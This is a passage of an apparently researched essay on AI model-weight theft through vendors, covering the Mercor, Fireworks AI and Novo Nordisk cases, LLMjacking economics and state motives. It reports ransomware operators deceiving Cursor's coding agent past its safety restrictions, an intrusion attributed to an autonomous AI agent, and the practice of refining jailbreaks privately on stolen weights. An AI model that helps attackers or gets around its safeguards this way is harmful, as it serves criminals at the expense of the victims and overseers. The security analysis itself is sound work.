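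Later reports left out this caution. Quiroz-Gutierrez credits the account to Bloomberg but says the guess was based on knowledge that hackers had obtained from Mercor. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* states as fact that the group got its information from the Mercor hack, and describes that information as covering Anthropic's "file systems" rather than only naming formats. The link appears in five places, but all five trace back to the same person, so the repetition does not make it well established. The Next Web, which also worked from Bloomberg's story, does not mention Mercor and refers only to the group's familiarity with Anthropic's conventions.

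The timing allows for a link. The intruder was in Mercor's systems until 30 March, Lapsus$ had released samples by 2 April, and the group found Mythos on 7 April. Mercor said that customers' information was affected very little, but a naming format fits in one line of text, so even a small leak could have included it. The link is plausible but unproven, and neither Anthropic nor Mercor has publicly confirmed it. Even if it is real, the contractor's permission probably mattered far more than the guess.

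The evidence that one breach can make another possible is firmer. The attackers used credentials stolen through Trivy to poison LiteLLM, and credentials stolen through LiteLLM to enter Mercor. PyPI describes a cycle in which malware collects publishing credentials from programmers' machines and the attackers use them to poison more packages. David reports a later case in which intruders used a stolen key, which Cursor had issued to Fireworks AI, to open a store of records, then used credentials in those records to tamper with a programming tool.

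Long after a supplier has changed its passwords, the thieves still know what its customers call their systems, who works on them and which other firms have access. They might sell this information to someone who wants model weights, so criminals who have no use for weights can raise V or R for somebody who does. Such breaches would then contribute to the risk to weights as well as being evidence about it, and a company that considered only what the criminals wanted would miss this.

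### Ordinary routes and limited losses

The intruders used a text message, a poisoned software package and a contractor's valid permission. These methods also work against companies outside AI, and none required getting past the defences around an AI developer's own systems. The Mythos group used a contractor's legitimate access much as the Coinbase thieves did, but without paying for it. A thief who wanted model weights could probably get at least as far as a supplier the same way.

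The losses were limited to what the suppliers could access. Mixpanel lost account details, Mercor lost personal data and perhaps some of its customers' methods, and the contractor's permission allowed the use of a model. Most of the information about these losses comes from the companies involved, which have an interest in reporting small ones. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if R depends mainly on the type of supplier. None of these suppliers is known to have held the weights of a leading closed model.

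Criminals break into firms that hold model weights. In November 2026, researchers found that attackers had stolen prompts, the requests users send to a model, from three inference providers. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to such firms, dropped all three. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) describes other breaches that month in which hackers sought tokens that give access to AI services. Prompts can contain passwords and business secrets, and tokens work immediately, so both are easier to use than a model that needs a data centre.

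Inference providers often run open-weight models, so the attackers may not have had access to any closed weights. They did have enough time to copy weights, because they stole prompts for months, and copying a terabyte takes far less time than that even over a slow connection.

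## Have outsiders ever obtained weights through a supplier or partner?

Bengio and colleagues found that no theft of weights had been confirmed up to December 2025, and no leading AI developer had announced one by early December 2026. But outsiders had already obtained weights without the owner's permission at least three times: NovelAI's in 2022, Meta's in 2023 and Mistral's in 2024. Whether these cases contradict the finding depends on what counts as theft.

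The *International AI Safety Report* covers the most capable general-purpose systems, which would exclude NovelAI's picture generator. It also mentions the "theft or leakage" of closed weights, and the Meta and Mistral cases look like leakage, since both companies had given copies to outsiders. The finding is therefore correct if theft means an intruder taking a leading model. That definition is too narrow for forecasting losses through suppliers, because a developer is no better off when a partner's employee posts the weights online than when an intruder steals them from the partner.

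### Three earlier leaks

NovelAI is a subscription service for AI-written stories and anime-style pictures. On 6 October 2022, three days after it launched a new image generator, someone broke into its GitHub account and other places where it stored code. NovelAI confirmed the break-in. Soon afterwards, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan shared more than 50 gigabytes of the company's files, including the image generator's weights. Hobbyists ran the model at home and mixed its weights into their own models, so NovelAI could not get them back.

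The intruder stole NovelAI's weights by getting into NovelAI's accounts. GitHub was a supplier to NovelAI in the broad sense, but there is no sign that GitHub's security failed, so the theft is a poor example of a vendor breach.

Outsiders obtained the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023, without needing to break in. Meta sent the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted a licence that banned commercial use. About a week later, a download link appeared on 4chan. The largest model had 65 billion weights, or 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, which takes about 17 minutes to copy at a gigabit per second. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating. In July 2023, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

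The Mistral leak came through a business partner. In January 2024 an unknown user posted a language model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a website where people publish models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer. The copy was quantised, meaning its weights had been rounded to make the files smaller, at some cost in quality. It also carried a watermark, a hidden sign of a copy's origin, which can help a developer trace a leak but did not prevent this one.

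In the formula, R was already close to 1 for that customer because Mistral had given it the weights. V depended on whether any employee with access would share them. A developer can run background checks on its own staff, but it has much less control over whom a customer hires or which employees can open the files.

Money does not appear to have driven any of these leaks. Whoever posted the files made them available to everyone, which destroyed any resale value, and no ransom demand became public. The people who leaked LLaMA and Miqu seem to have wanted others to use them. The NovelAI intruder's motive is unknown, and someone may have tried to sell the files privately and given up. Judging by the public evidence, though, the people who had leaked weights by 2024 were mostly enthusiasts, who rarely appear in the record of financially motivated vendor breaches.

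The owners also had less to protect than a leading developer has today. NovelAI had built its image generator on Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model. Meta intended to share LLaMA with many researchers. Mensch said that Mistral had trained the leaked model from Llama 2 and distributed it quite openly. A company that considered a model its main asset would presumably hand out fewer copies, so a leading closed model would probably leak less easily by the same routes than these three cases suggest.

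### The breaches at Fireworks AI

Two companies that store models for other people reported intrusions in 2026. One was Hugging Face, where Miqu had appeared. Most of what it hosts is public, so the main worry was that an intruder might alter a model that many people download. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. The company attributes the entire intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, so the incident is weak evidence of how financially motivated criminals behave.

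The other was Fireworks AI, an inference provider in San Mateo, California. Its two breaches in October 2026 are the closest test so far of whether financially motivated vendor breaches lead to the theft of model weights. Fireworks runs open-weight models for its customers and lets them train their own versions, so it holds unpublished weights. The company linked at least the first breach to a criminal group. Most of the dates below come from David and from 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese news summary of the company's November bulletin.

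| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks finds that someone is misusing its internal credentials |
| 7 October | An intruder uses stolen credentials to read Uber's data |
| 9 October | Fireworks publishes its first bulletin and notifies Uber, which cuts the connection |
| 23 October | A cloud provider that hosts Fireworks' research machines has a security incident |
| 24 October | An intruder reaches those machines through the provider, and Fireworks detects it the same day |
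| 29 October | A tampered programming tool appears in Cursor's marketplace |
| 2 November | Fireworks notifies Notion |
| 9 November | Fireworks reports that the breach also affected "incomplete models" |

In the first breach, the intruder used Fireworks' internal credentials to read settings for evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. Customers had stored keys and tokens in those settings so that the jobs could connect to other services. Fireworks has not explained how the intruder got the internal credentials. According to David, Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (requests to models and their answers).

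The update of 9 November described a larger loss. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the investigation found the early October breach had affected account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". If this is the breach the company's first statement described, what it said about models held for a month. A supplier's early assurance that it has no evidence of access to weights is therefore weak evidence that they are safe, because investigators have barely started when the supplier gives it.

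On 24 October an intruder got in through one of Fireworks' suppliers. The intruder reached the development machines through the cloud provider and ran a program on them that exposed more customer data. The Claims Journal story cites a person familiar with the matter who said the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. It is hard to tell from the number of files whether weights were among them, because a large model may fill a hundred big files, while a dataset of the same total size may consist of many thousands of small ones.

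Supplier assessments can miss the risk of this kind of breach. A developer can question an inference provider about its security and still know nothing about the company that hosts the provider's research machines. V therefore has to include the suppliers' suppliers, at least where they could reach the same files.

### Uber, Cursor and Notion

Some of Fireworks' customers had given it keys to their own systems as well as data, which added to the damage.

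The Fireworks AI breach exposed Uber drivers' licence details. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) counts 7,870 people from Uber's notices to three states: 3,430 in South Carolina, 2,567 in Massachusetts and 1,873 in Rhode Island. The full number is higher, because Uber also notified people in California and Illinois without giving a count. According to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026), Uber had found no misuse of the data and offered the drivers free credit monitoring.

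Accounts differ on where the licences were. Bureau of AI says they were in Uber's account with the provider. David, drawing on Uber's notice to the Iowa attorney general, says they were in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks to use. David's account is more specific and closer to Uber's own words. If it is right, the intruder used a supplier's login to enter an environment that Uber had set up, and Uber's alarms did not go off, probably because the login was valid.

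The timing would also matter for weights. Fireworks found the misuse on 6 October, but the intruder still read Uber's data on 7 October. 林 reports that Fireworks began notifying customers that day, but Uber did not hear about it until the 9th. At a gigabit per second, two days is enough to copy more than 20 terabytes. Finding a breach therefore protects a model only if the supplier can also close every path to the weights within hours.

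Cursor had given Fireworks a key to one of its own storage areas. It used the area to share records of sessions with its coding agents, mostly from 2025, from users who had not turned on its privacy setting. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes what followed:

1. The attacker obtained the key from Fireworks and copied the records.
2. A few of the records contained passwords or keys that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used these to get into some of the online tools that Cursor's staff worked with.
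3. In those tools the attacker found old source code, customer-support emails and more credentials, including some that users had sent to the support team.
4. With one of the stolen credentials, the attacker placed altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, which lets programmers use Anthropic's coding assistant inside Cursor, in the store from which Cursor's users install add-ons.

The altered extension was available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. Anthropic did not publish it, and the attacker did not exploit any flaw in Anthropic's product. The cleanup instructions in Cursor's *Security notice* cover SSH, the standard way of logging in to a remote computer, so the attacker may have wanted access to other machines.

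Fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers had keys exposed in the records, but that was enough to start the chain. This makes R hard to judge from a list of what a supplier holds. Fireworks had a key that could only read one set of old records, and few reviewers would have considered it a path to Cursor's add-on store. A read-only limit would not protect weights, since a thief only needs to read them. If a developer let an inference provider collect new models from its storage with a similar key, anyone who stole the key could collect them too.

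Cursor ships its program from a separate code system, which it says the attacker never accessed. The last activity Cursor saw was an attempt on 1 November, which it blocked.

Notion learned in stages what intruders had accessed at Fireworks. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks told it on 2 November that the intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Notion disconnected from Fireworks by the next morning and deleted its data there on 4 November. On 6 November Fireworks told it that the intruders might have accessed customer data. On 8 November Fireworks confirmed the final set, which included chat transcripts from under 1% of Notion's workspaces, most of them without the writer's name. Notion had deleted Fireworks' copy by then, but this could not remove copies the intruders held.

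All three companies trace their losses to Fireworks. David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three losses.

### What happened to the models

Fireworks' phrase "incomplete models" could mean several things, including models that were still in training. 杨 reads it that way and refers to unfinished weights. Training programs save copies at intervals so that a crash does not waste the whole run, and a copy saved near the end may work almost as well as the finished model.

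It could also mean that the intruders reached only some of a model's files, which would leave them without a working model. 林's Chinese wording, "not complete", fits either reading.

The phrase could also refer to adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. Many companies train an adapter to adjust an open-weight model to their needs, rather than training a whole model. An adapter is incomplete because it does nothing without the larger model. But anyone can download that model, so losing an adapter would be about as bad for the customer as losing the whole customised version.

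The location of the damage suggests that any weights exposed were more likely to be adapters or the products of unfinished training than finished models. Fireworks reported effects on evaluation settings, datasets and development machines, which are all used to build and test models. It found none on its inference service, where finished models run. Its precautions are consistent with this. According to 杨, it switched off the tools customers use to upload and download their own datasets, and moved some training jobs to an isolated environment. Fireworks' development systems differ from the tightly controlled training clusters that *CloakLM* describes, because customers and engineers are always moving files in and out.

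It is also uncertain whether the intruders copied the models. Greig writes that cybercriminals stole "AI-specific data", while 林 mentions only unauthorized access. In the passage Claims Journal quotes, Fireworks says that the breach "impacted" the models, which could mean either. Investigators can often tell that someone opened a storage area but not which files they copied. The owners should assume that the intruders have copies of the models, just as Notion advises its customers to assume about their chats.

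Fireworks has not said whose models they were. They probably belonged to customers, because Fireworks referred to a limited set of accounts. Notion used Fireworks to run open-weight models, whose weights are already public, so their exposure would be no loss. Cursor is more likely to own private weights, because it calls Fireworks a training and inference vendor. But Cursor does not mention weights in its account of what the attacker did and did not reach. Uber's notices concern its drivers' data. Most of Fireworks' more than 10,000 customers have made no public statement.

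Nothing connects the incident to a leading developer's closed model. Fireworks is not among the six cloud firms on OpenAI's vendor list, and neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has reported a loss there. The most likely victims are companies that had customised an open-weight model with their own data. Such a model can be valuable to its owner and the owner's competitors, but it would give a thief few, if any, abilities that the best open-weight models lack.

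### Who was behind it

Fireworks linked the first breach to a financially motivated group that, according to Bot Mutiny, aims to profit from LLMjacking, or reselling stolen access to language models. The intruder first went for the evaluation settings, which contained keys and tokens, and this fits that aim. Fireworks made the attribution itself, though the security firm Palo Alto Networks was helping with the investigation.

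It is less clear who carried out the second breach, and Claims Journal reports that Fireworks gave no information about who was responsible. 杨 treats both breaches as stages of one attack by a profit-seeking gang, and David also links the activity as a whole to the group. The update, as quoted by Greig, refers to "the unauthorized third party", which could mean the same intruder as before or whoever had attacked the cloud provider. Two breaches of one company within three weeks may well be connected, for instance if the first exposed a credential that worked at the provider. But several criminal groups were looking for tokens at AI firms that autumn, so a coincidence is also plausible.

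If the same group was responsible for both, it got into an inference provider twice, by different paths, in under three weeks. That is strong evidence about V for a firm that holds weights, but weaker evidence about T, because the group seems to have been looking for tokens and to have found the models in the process. Such a group could still take weights it came across. Neither Fireworks nor the three customers have reported that anyone tried to sell a model or hold one for ransom.

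## Could a criminal make money from a stolen model?

The Fireworks attackers' interest in keys and tokens makes sense if stolen access is more profitable than stolen weights. A thief who had a closed model's weights could sell access to the model, use it to commit other crimes, sell the files to a rival or a government, or demand a ransom from the developer. For attackers who want money, T, the chance that a capable attacker tries, depends largely on how profitable these options are.

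### How stolen access became a business

Criminals already sell access to closed models without having the weights. The security firm Sysdig coined the word LLMjacking for attacks that researchers first documented in mid-2024. By January 2026, some groups specialized in this trade. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign in which linked groups found exposed AI systems, checked that they worked and sold access to them. Researchers' decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions.

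The fullest account is Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which the company's threat analysts wrote with Mandiant, its incident-response firm. It draws on break-ins that Mandiant handled in 2026 at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, and other summaries of the report describe a business with five steps:

1. The attacker gets a credential, most often a key or token for a company's cloud account. Some come from code that programmers have carelessly published. One group ran a fake sign-up page where people pasted in a working token, which let the group skip passwords and second login checks.
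2. The attacker tests the key by asking a model for a single token of output, a request too small to set off an alarm.
3. Once inside the account, the attacker searches code, logs and databases for more credentials. In several cases the victim had never used the cloud provider's AI service, so the attacker switched it on.
4. A reseller pools the stolen access and passes customers' requests through it. Google calls these resellers "LLM Mixers". They are often separate from the people who break in.
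5. The customers use the model, and the provider bills the victim until somebody notices and cancels the key.

Google has seen stolen access run up charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and up to $1 million in total at some organisations before they cut it off. One reseller, Jet Night, offers unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, and that Google believes Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys. An attacker who supplied it with keys made more than 500,000 calls to models in under eight hours and left the victim owing nearly $1 million. Jet Night would need a month's payment from more than 16,000 customers to cover that bill itself.

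These are extreme cases. *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026) points out that Google does not give the number of victims or their total losses, so nobody can work out an average. It also mentions a non-profit that evaluates AI models, where thieves used a stolen key to spend about $600,000 in three weeks, or roughly $28,600 a day.

The victim's bill is also much larger than the criminal's income. IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting, puts the lowest black-market price at 3% of the official one. At that price, $1 million worth of use would bring in $30,000, most of it profit because the victim pays for the computing. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over secretly mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

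The weakness of the business is that keys stop working. Jet Night has announced several outages to its customers, probably because victims had found the break-ins and cancelled their keys. Attackers try to keep their access. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes one who kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts while watching the victim's bill rise.

### What it costs to run a stolen copy

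Nobody can cancel a copy of the weights, so a thief who had one could offer customers a steadier service, but the thief would have to supply the computers. Large models run on graphics processors, chips that do many calculations at once, and the weights have to fit in the chips' memory. A data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory. Eight of them have 1,128 gigabytes, which is enough to load a one-terabyte model but leaves little room for keeping track of conversations in progress. These chips are usually rented in machines of eight, so a thief with many customers would want two machines, or 16 chips.

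Suppose each chip rents for $3 an hour. The cost is then

**16 × $3 × 24 = $1,152 a day**

The $3 rent is an assumption, and rents vary with demand and contract length. The table shows how much the answer depends on the rent.

| Assumed rent per chip | Cost per day | Cost per 30 days | Subscribers at $60 needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 an hour | $768 | $23,040 | 384 |
| $3 an hour | $1,152 | $34,560 | 576 |
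| $6 an hour | $2,304 | $69,120 | 1,152 |

A successful criminal could afford any of these sums. Google's reason for thinking that Jet Night needs stolen keys applies to a reseller who would otherwise buy access at the developer's prices, so it doesn't rule out a profit for a thief with the weights, who pays only for the hardware. But 16 chips might not be enough to serve 576 people on an unlimited plan, since the attacker who supplied Jet Night averaged at least 17 calls a second.

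Competition is a bigger problem than rent. A reseller with stolen keys has no computing bill and can undercut anyone who has one. If the going rate fell to 3% of the official price, a thief who paid $1,152 a day in rent would have to sell output officially priced at $38,400 a day to break even. That is possible only if the developer charges more than 33 times what the thief pays for hardware.

The thief could also try to rent graphics processors through a hijacked cloud account, leaving the victim with the bill. Google lists this among the ways these attackers make money. But an attacker with such an account can often switch on the cloud provider's own AI service, as in the third step above, and sell access to that instead. The stolen weights would then help only if the model isn't on sale or customers want one without safeguards.

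Banerjee's short post *Why Steal Model Weights?* reaches a similar conclusion about a much richer attacker. Banerjee argues that even a state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen OpenAI model, because it lacks the chips and could not match the low costs that come with OpenAI's size. Banerjee allows an exception if the developer has not yet released the model and nothing on the market performs as well for the price, but expects the developer to then release its best model and win the customers back, unless corporate bureaucracy slows it down.

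That response fails when the developer withheld the model because it was dangerous. Anthropic could hardly have opened Claude Mythos Preview to everyone in April 2026 just to compete with a thief. A stolen copy would have had no legal competitor, at least for a while, and some of the thief's customers would have been the people Anthropic was trying to keep away from the model.

### Free substitutes

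Banerjee also argues that open-weight models could lower the price of a stolen closed model. If they are only a couple of months behind the best closed models, a buyer gains little from a stolen one, since an equivalent will soon be free.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score on a set of tests and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If the three-month gap persists, a thief who steals a model on the day of its release has about three months before a free model can do the same work, while a thief who steals it two months later has about one month.

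The gap is wider for hacking, the ability criminals are most likely to pay for. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 estimate from the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. That gives the thief about twice as long, though the figure is an average over many tasks, and exploiting a particular weakness in a bank's systems may take more or less skill.

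Neither estimate covers models that developers have finished but not released. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For an unreleased model, the thief's lead is therefore the time left until release plus the usual gap between release and a free equivalent. A general-purpose model stolen two months before its release would have no free equivalent for about five months.

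The legitimate market suggests that a lead of a few months is worth quite a lot. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged in August that two open-weight models could do many of the same coding and agent tasks that had taken Anthropic's annual revenue above $65 billion, yet plenty of customers evidently still pay for the closed version. So Banerjee's argument can't mean that a short lead is worthless. But those customers also pay for a legal, dependable service with customer support, which a criminal can't sell them. The price of a stolen model would reflect only how much more it can do than open-weight models, and that difference shrinks with each open-weight release.

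### Using the model for other crimes

A gang that used a stolen model itself would not have to undercut anyone's prices, because its income would come from the victims of its other crimes. Rent of $1,152 a day is trivial beside a ransom of millions. The model's value to the gang would depend on how much it adds to the tools the gang already has.

The AI tools that criminals already use are good. IBTimes UK's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Told Cursor AI It Was a 'Test'* (2026) reports that operators of the Aurora ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, got past the safety restrictions of Cursor's coding agent and used it in attacks on seven companies. *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) reports that another gang, FulcrumSec, claimed to have used a victim's own OpenAI key to have ChatGPT summarise the data it had stolen from them. With a stolen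 model, such groups would not have to get past safety restrictions by deception, and nobody could monitor their requests. The model would also be some months ahead of anything they could download in its hacking ability.

But better hacking does not always bring in more money. Uren describes one person who used language models to break into nine Mexican government agencies within weeks, and another in Ethiopia who hacked at least 14 companies. Both struggled to turn their access into cash. Established gangs have less trouble doing this, and Uren thinks two of them use AI to attack more companies because fewer victims now pay. A stolen model would be worth most to a group like that because it already knows how to get money from its victims.

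### The Novo Nordisk models

A thief who sells the files or holds them for ransom needs computers only to store them. Criminals already routinely demand ransom for stolen data. *Out of the Crypt* (2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, reports that criminals locked the victim's files in 78% of the extortion cases Unit 42 saw in 2025, down from around 90% or more. In the rest, they evidently relied on other threats, such as publishing the stolen data.

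The closest known case of extortion over weights involves Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic. In June 2026 the group FulcrumSec demanded $25 million to keep 1.3 terabytes of the company's data private. Information Age's *Ozempic maker Novo Nordisk hit with $US25m ransom* reports that the group claimed to have 33 trained models and 75 datasets from Novo's Hugging Face accounts, which made up 1.06 terabytes of the total. The rest included source code, drug formulas and personal records, so the $25 million demand covered more than the weights.

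The Next Web's *Hacking group claims it breached Novo Nordisk and demanded $25m* reports that Novo confirmed someone had broken into its systems and refused to pay. Most of the other details come from the thieves. Insurance Business' *Ozempic maker Novo Nordisk hit with $25 million ransom demand* says that Reuters could not verify the data, although one security researcher told Reuters that the group's claims are usually sound.

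If this claim is sound too, financially motivated criminals copied private weights from an outside company's servers and tried to make money from them. That goes further than anything reported at Fireworks. The group says it started with credentials exposed in the code of Novo's websites, and there is no sign that Hugging Face's own security failed, so this isn't a clean example of a vendor breach. The group also says that nobody noticed it in the Hugging Face accounts until it had finished copying and contacted Novo.

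The thieves had trouble judging what they had stolen. They admitted that 99% of what the models could do was "over our heads", and Uren reports that they used a team of AI agents to analyse the models. After Novo refused to pay, they looked for private buyers. Paubox's *Fulcrumsec leaks Novo Nordisk's alleged AI and ML ecosystem* reports their claim that there was a good deal of interest from China. They then said they had decided to publish 30 models and 70 datasets for free rather than sell them to a laboratory for "a few million dollars".

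Thieves have reason to exaggerate the offers they turn down, so a few million dollars is probably more than buyers would have paid. These were specialised models for drug research, and few companies could use them. A leading general-purpose model would have many more possible users but also much closer free substitutes. The way the case ended may matter more to a developer than the price, because thieves who fail to sell the weights can still publish them for anyone to use.

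### Rivals and governments as buyers

Banerjee suggests that a government might pay $100 million or more for a leading model, but doubts that the weights have much financial value, partly because open-weight models are close behind. No such sale is publicly known, so the figure is a guess. How a government would use the model is a separate question.

A company that bought stolen weights would need the hardware to run them and would have to hide where they came from. Banerjee describes how the developer could catch it by training the model to respond in a peculiar way to a secret phrase, then trying the phrase on the suspect's service. A company that used the model only internally would be harder to catch. Banerjee also thinks weights reveal little about how to build the next model beyond the architecture, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents. A rival might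 learn more from the labelling instructions and training strategies that thieves may have taken from Mercor.

Rivals can also extract a model's abilities through distillation instead of buying stolen weights, which lowers what they would pay a thief. IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026) reports that in September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models on an industrial scale.

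Stolen weights can also be sold more than once, so no buyer can be sure of being the only one. A buyer who wants an advantage over competitors will pay less for weights those competitors may soon have.

### Ransom for an unreleased model

None of this would protect a developer from extortion. An extortionist needs neither chips nor customers, and can prove possession by sending the developer a small slice of the weights to compare with the original. An unreleased model may also have no free substitute.

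The most that a developer should rationally pay, leaving aside the encouragement to other thieves, is

**(p₀ − p₁) × L**

where L is the loss it would suffer if the weights spread, p₀ is the chance that they spread if it refuses, and p₁ the chance if it pays. Suppose the loss would be $200 million. If payment cuts the chance from 90% to 50%, it is worth up to $80 million. If the developer thinks the thief will probably sell the files anyway, and payment cuts the chance only to 80%, it is worth $20 million. These numbers are invented, but they show why a criminal's reputation for keeping promises affects the price as much as the value of the model does.

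L could be small for a model already on sale. The developer's business customers are unlikely to switch to a stolen copy that they can't legally use, and free models will catch up within months. L is larger for an unreleased model, because a leak would show competitors what is coming. It is largest for a model that the developer has withheld as too dangerous, because a leak could lead to serious crimes, lawsuits and government intervention. Withheld models are therefore the strongest case for thinking that a criminal could make money from stolen weights.

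An extortionist loses leverage over time, though, because the developer can keep negotiating while it prepares the release or warns the people at risk. FulcrumSec complained that Novo did something like this, answering its messages for several weeks until the company disclosed the breach. Unreleased products do give thieves other ways to apply pressure. *The GTA VI leaks are breaking the internet* (Kapko, 2026) describes an extortion campaign over an unfinished video game that involved a week of daily leaks, a manifesto and a joke cryptocurrency. A thief couldn't leak a model in useful instalments like that, because part of the weights won't run, but could publish the model's answers to embarrassing questions.

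An extortionist can also destroy weights instead of copying them. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a campaign known as JadePuffer used ransomware built to wipe AI model files in July 2026. A developer with a separate backup has little to fear from this. The people behind JadePuffer also had not worked out how to get paid. Uren says an earlier ransom note asked for payment to a sample address from Bitcoin's documentation.

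By early December 2026, no ransom demand over a leading developer's closed weights had become public. In spring 2026, ForkLog's *A fake OpenAI repository spread an infostealer, Mistral AI faced extortion* reported an extortion threat against Mistral, the closest case among companies that train general-purpose models. GajShield's *TeamPCP hackers advertise Mistral AI code repos for sale* says TeamPCP, the group that had poisoned LiteLLM, was selling Mistral's source code. Mistral confirmed that intruders had got into a system that manages its code, but said its research and testing environments were not affected.

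Victims who refuse to pay are overrepresented in the public record, because thieves publish the data they stole from them but keep quiet about companies that pay. *AISN 71 Cyberattacks and Datacenter Moratorium Bill*, an AI safety newsletter, cites an unnamed person who said that Mercor paid what its hackers demanded. If that is true, criminals have already made money from breaching an AI supplier, and stolen personal records and training data were enough to extort the payment.

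A criminal who wanted an unreleased model would also have fewer suppliers to attack, because a model still in training is normally on one tightly guarded cluster and not yet with any inference provider. The weights with the highest ransom value are therefore accessible to the fewest vendors for most of the time before their release.

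## What would a state want with weights, and would it come through a vendor?

A government can gain from stolen weights without selling them, so the low prices that discourage criminals are a poor guide to T, the chance of an attempt, when the attacker is a state.

The theft of security-clearance files from the Office of Personnel Management is an example of such a gain. Jeffrey, who used to work on Anthropic's security team and heads the nonprofit Palisade Research, described the consequences in a February 2024 talk. The CIA kept its staff records in a different database, but some of its officers worked abroad posing as State Department diplomats. Real diplomats appeared in the stolen files and these officers did not, so China could work out who they were, a discovery that would have been of no use to a criminal gang. The United States had to withdraw officers from several countries as a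 result.

### What a state could do with a copy

Banerjee thinks the most valuable model to steal would be an unreleased one that speeds up AI research. In one example, a future OpenAI model makes the company's research five times as fast, and a country that is behind steals the model and gets the same speedup. The country would then do fifteen months of work in three, gaining a year.

A thief with fewer chips than the developer would probably gain less. AI research involves a lot of waiting for experiments to run, and a cleverer model can't shorten all of that. If a share s of a laboratory's time goes on work that the model does m times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the laboratory as a whole speeds up by a factor of

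**1 / ((1 − s) + s/m)**

With m = 5 and s = 0.5, the factor is about 1.7. Three months of work then produce what used to take five, so the country gains two months instead of twelve. Running copies of the model also requires chips, which the country has to buy or divert from its experiments.

Banerjee suspects that developers would tighten security after a theft, so a state might get only one chance to steal weights, though Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if it got many. A state that expected only one chance would have a reason to wait for a model worth stealing. The lack of a known theft so far is as consistent with waiting as with a lack of interest.

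A state could also remove the safeguards from a stolen model. According to Jeffrey, Palisade did this to Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Banerjee lists mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development among the possible uses of a model without safeguards. But a state can do the same to any open-weight model, so a stolen model adds only the capabilities that open-weight models lack.

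A state could also study the stolen model for weaknesses and use them to attack people who rely on the original. Companies and government offices let closed models read their email and write their software. Someone who wants to trick such a model into leaking a document normally has to try one message after another on the developer's service, where the developer may notice. With the weights, an attacker can practise in private and calculate how each small change to a message shifts the model's answer. A trick that works on the copy should work on the original until the developer retrains it or adds a filter. The model doesn't have to be the best available for this purpose, as long as the state's targets use it.

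### What weights would not give it

A state that wants to build its own leading models would learn little from weights about how the developer trained them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect training methods, explains that a thief can use weights at once, while a good method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. It cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a developer that keeps improving its methods can match today's model in two years with an eighth of the computing power, but a thief would not get those improvements from today's weights alone.

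Training methods are harder to use than weights, and are of little value to a government without the chips, data and engineers to train a large model. A government that has all three might prefer the methods, while one that lacks engineers but can get some chips might prefer the weights.

Ordinary vendors, such as Mercor, are a better source of methods than of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some valuable methods are short enough to explain in a brief conversation or display on a screen, so phone cameras, which the Coinbase thieves used, would also work well for stealing a page of training notes. A state could therefore learn a lot from an AI developer's vendors without gaining access to a model.

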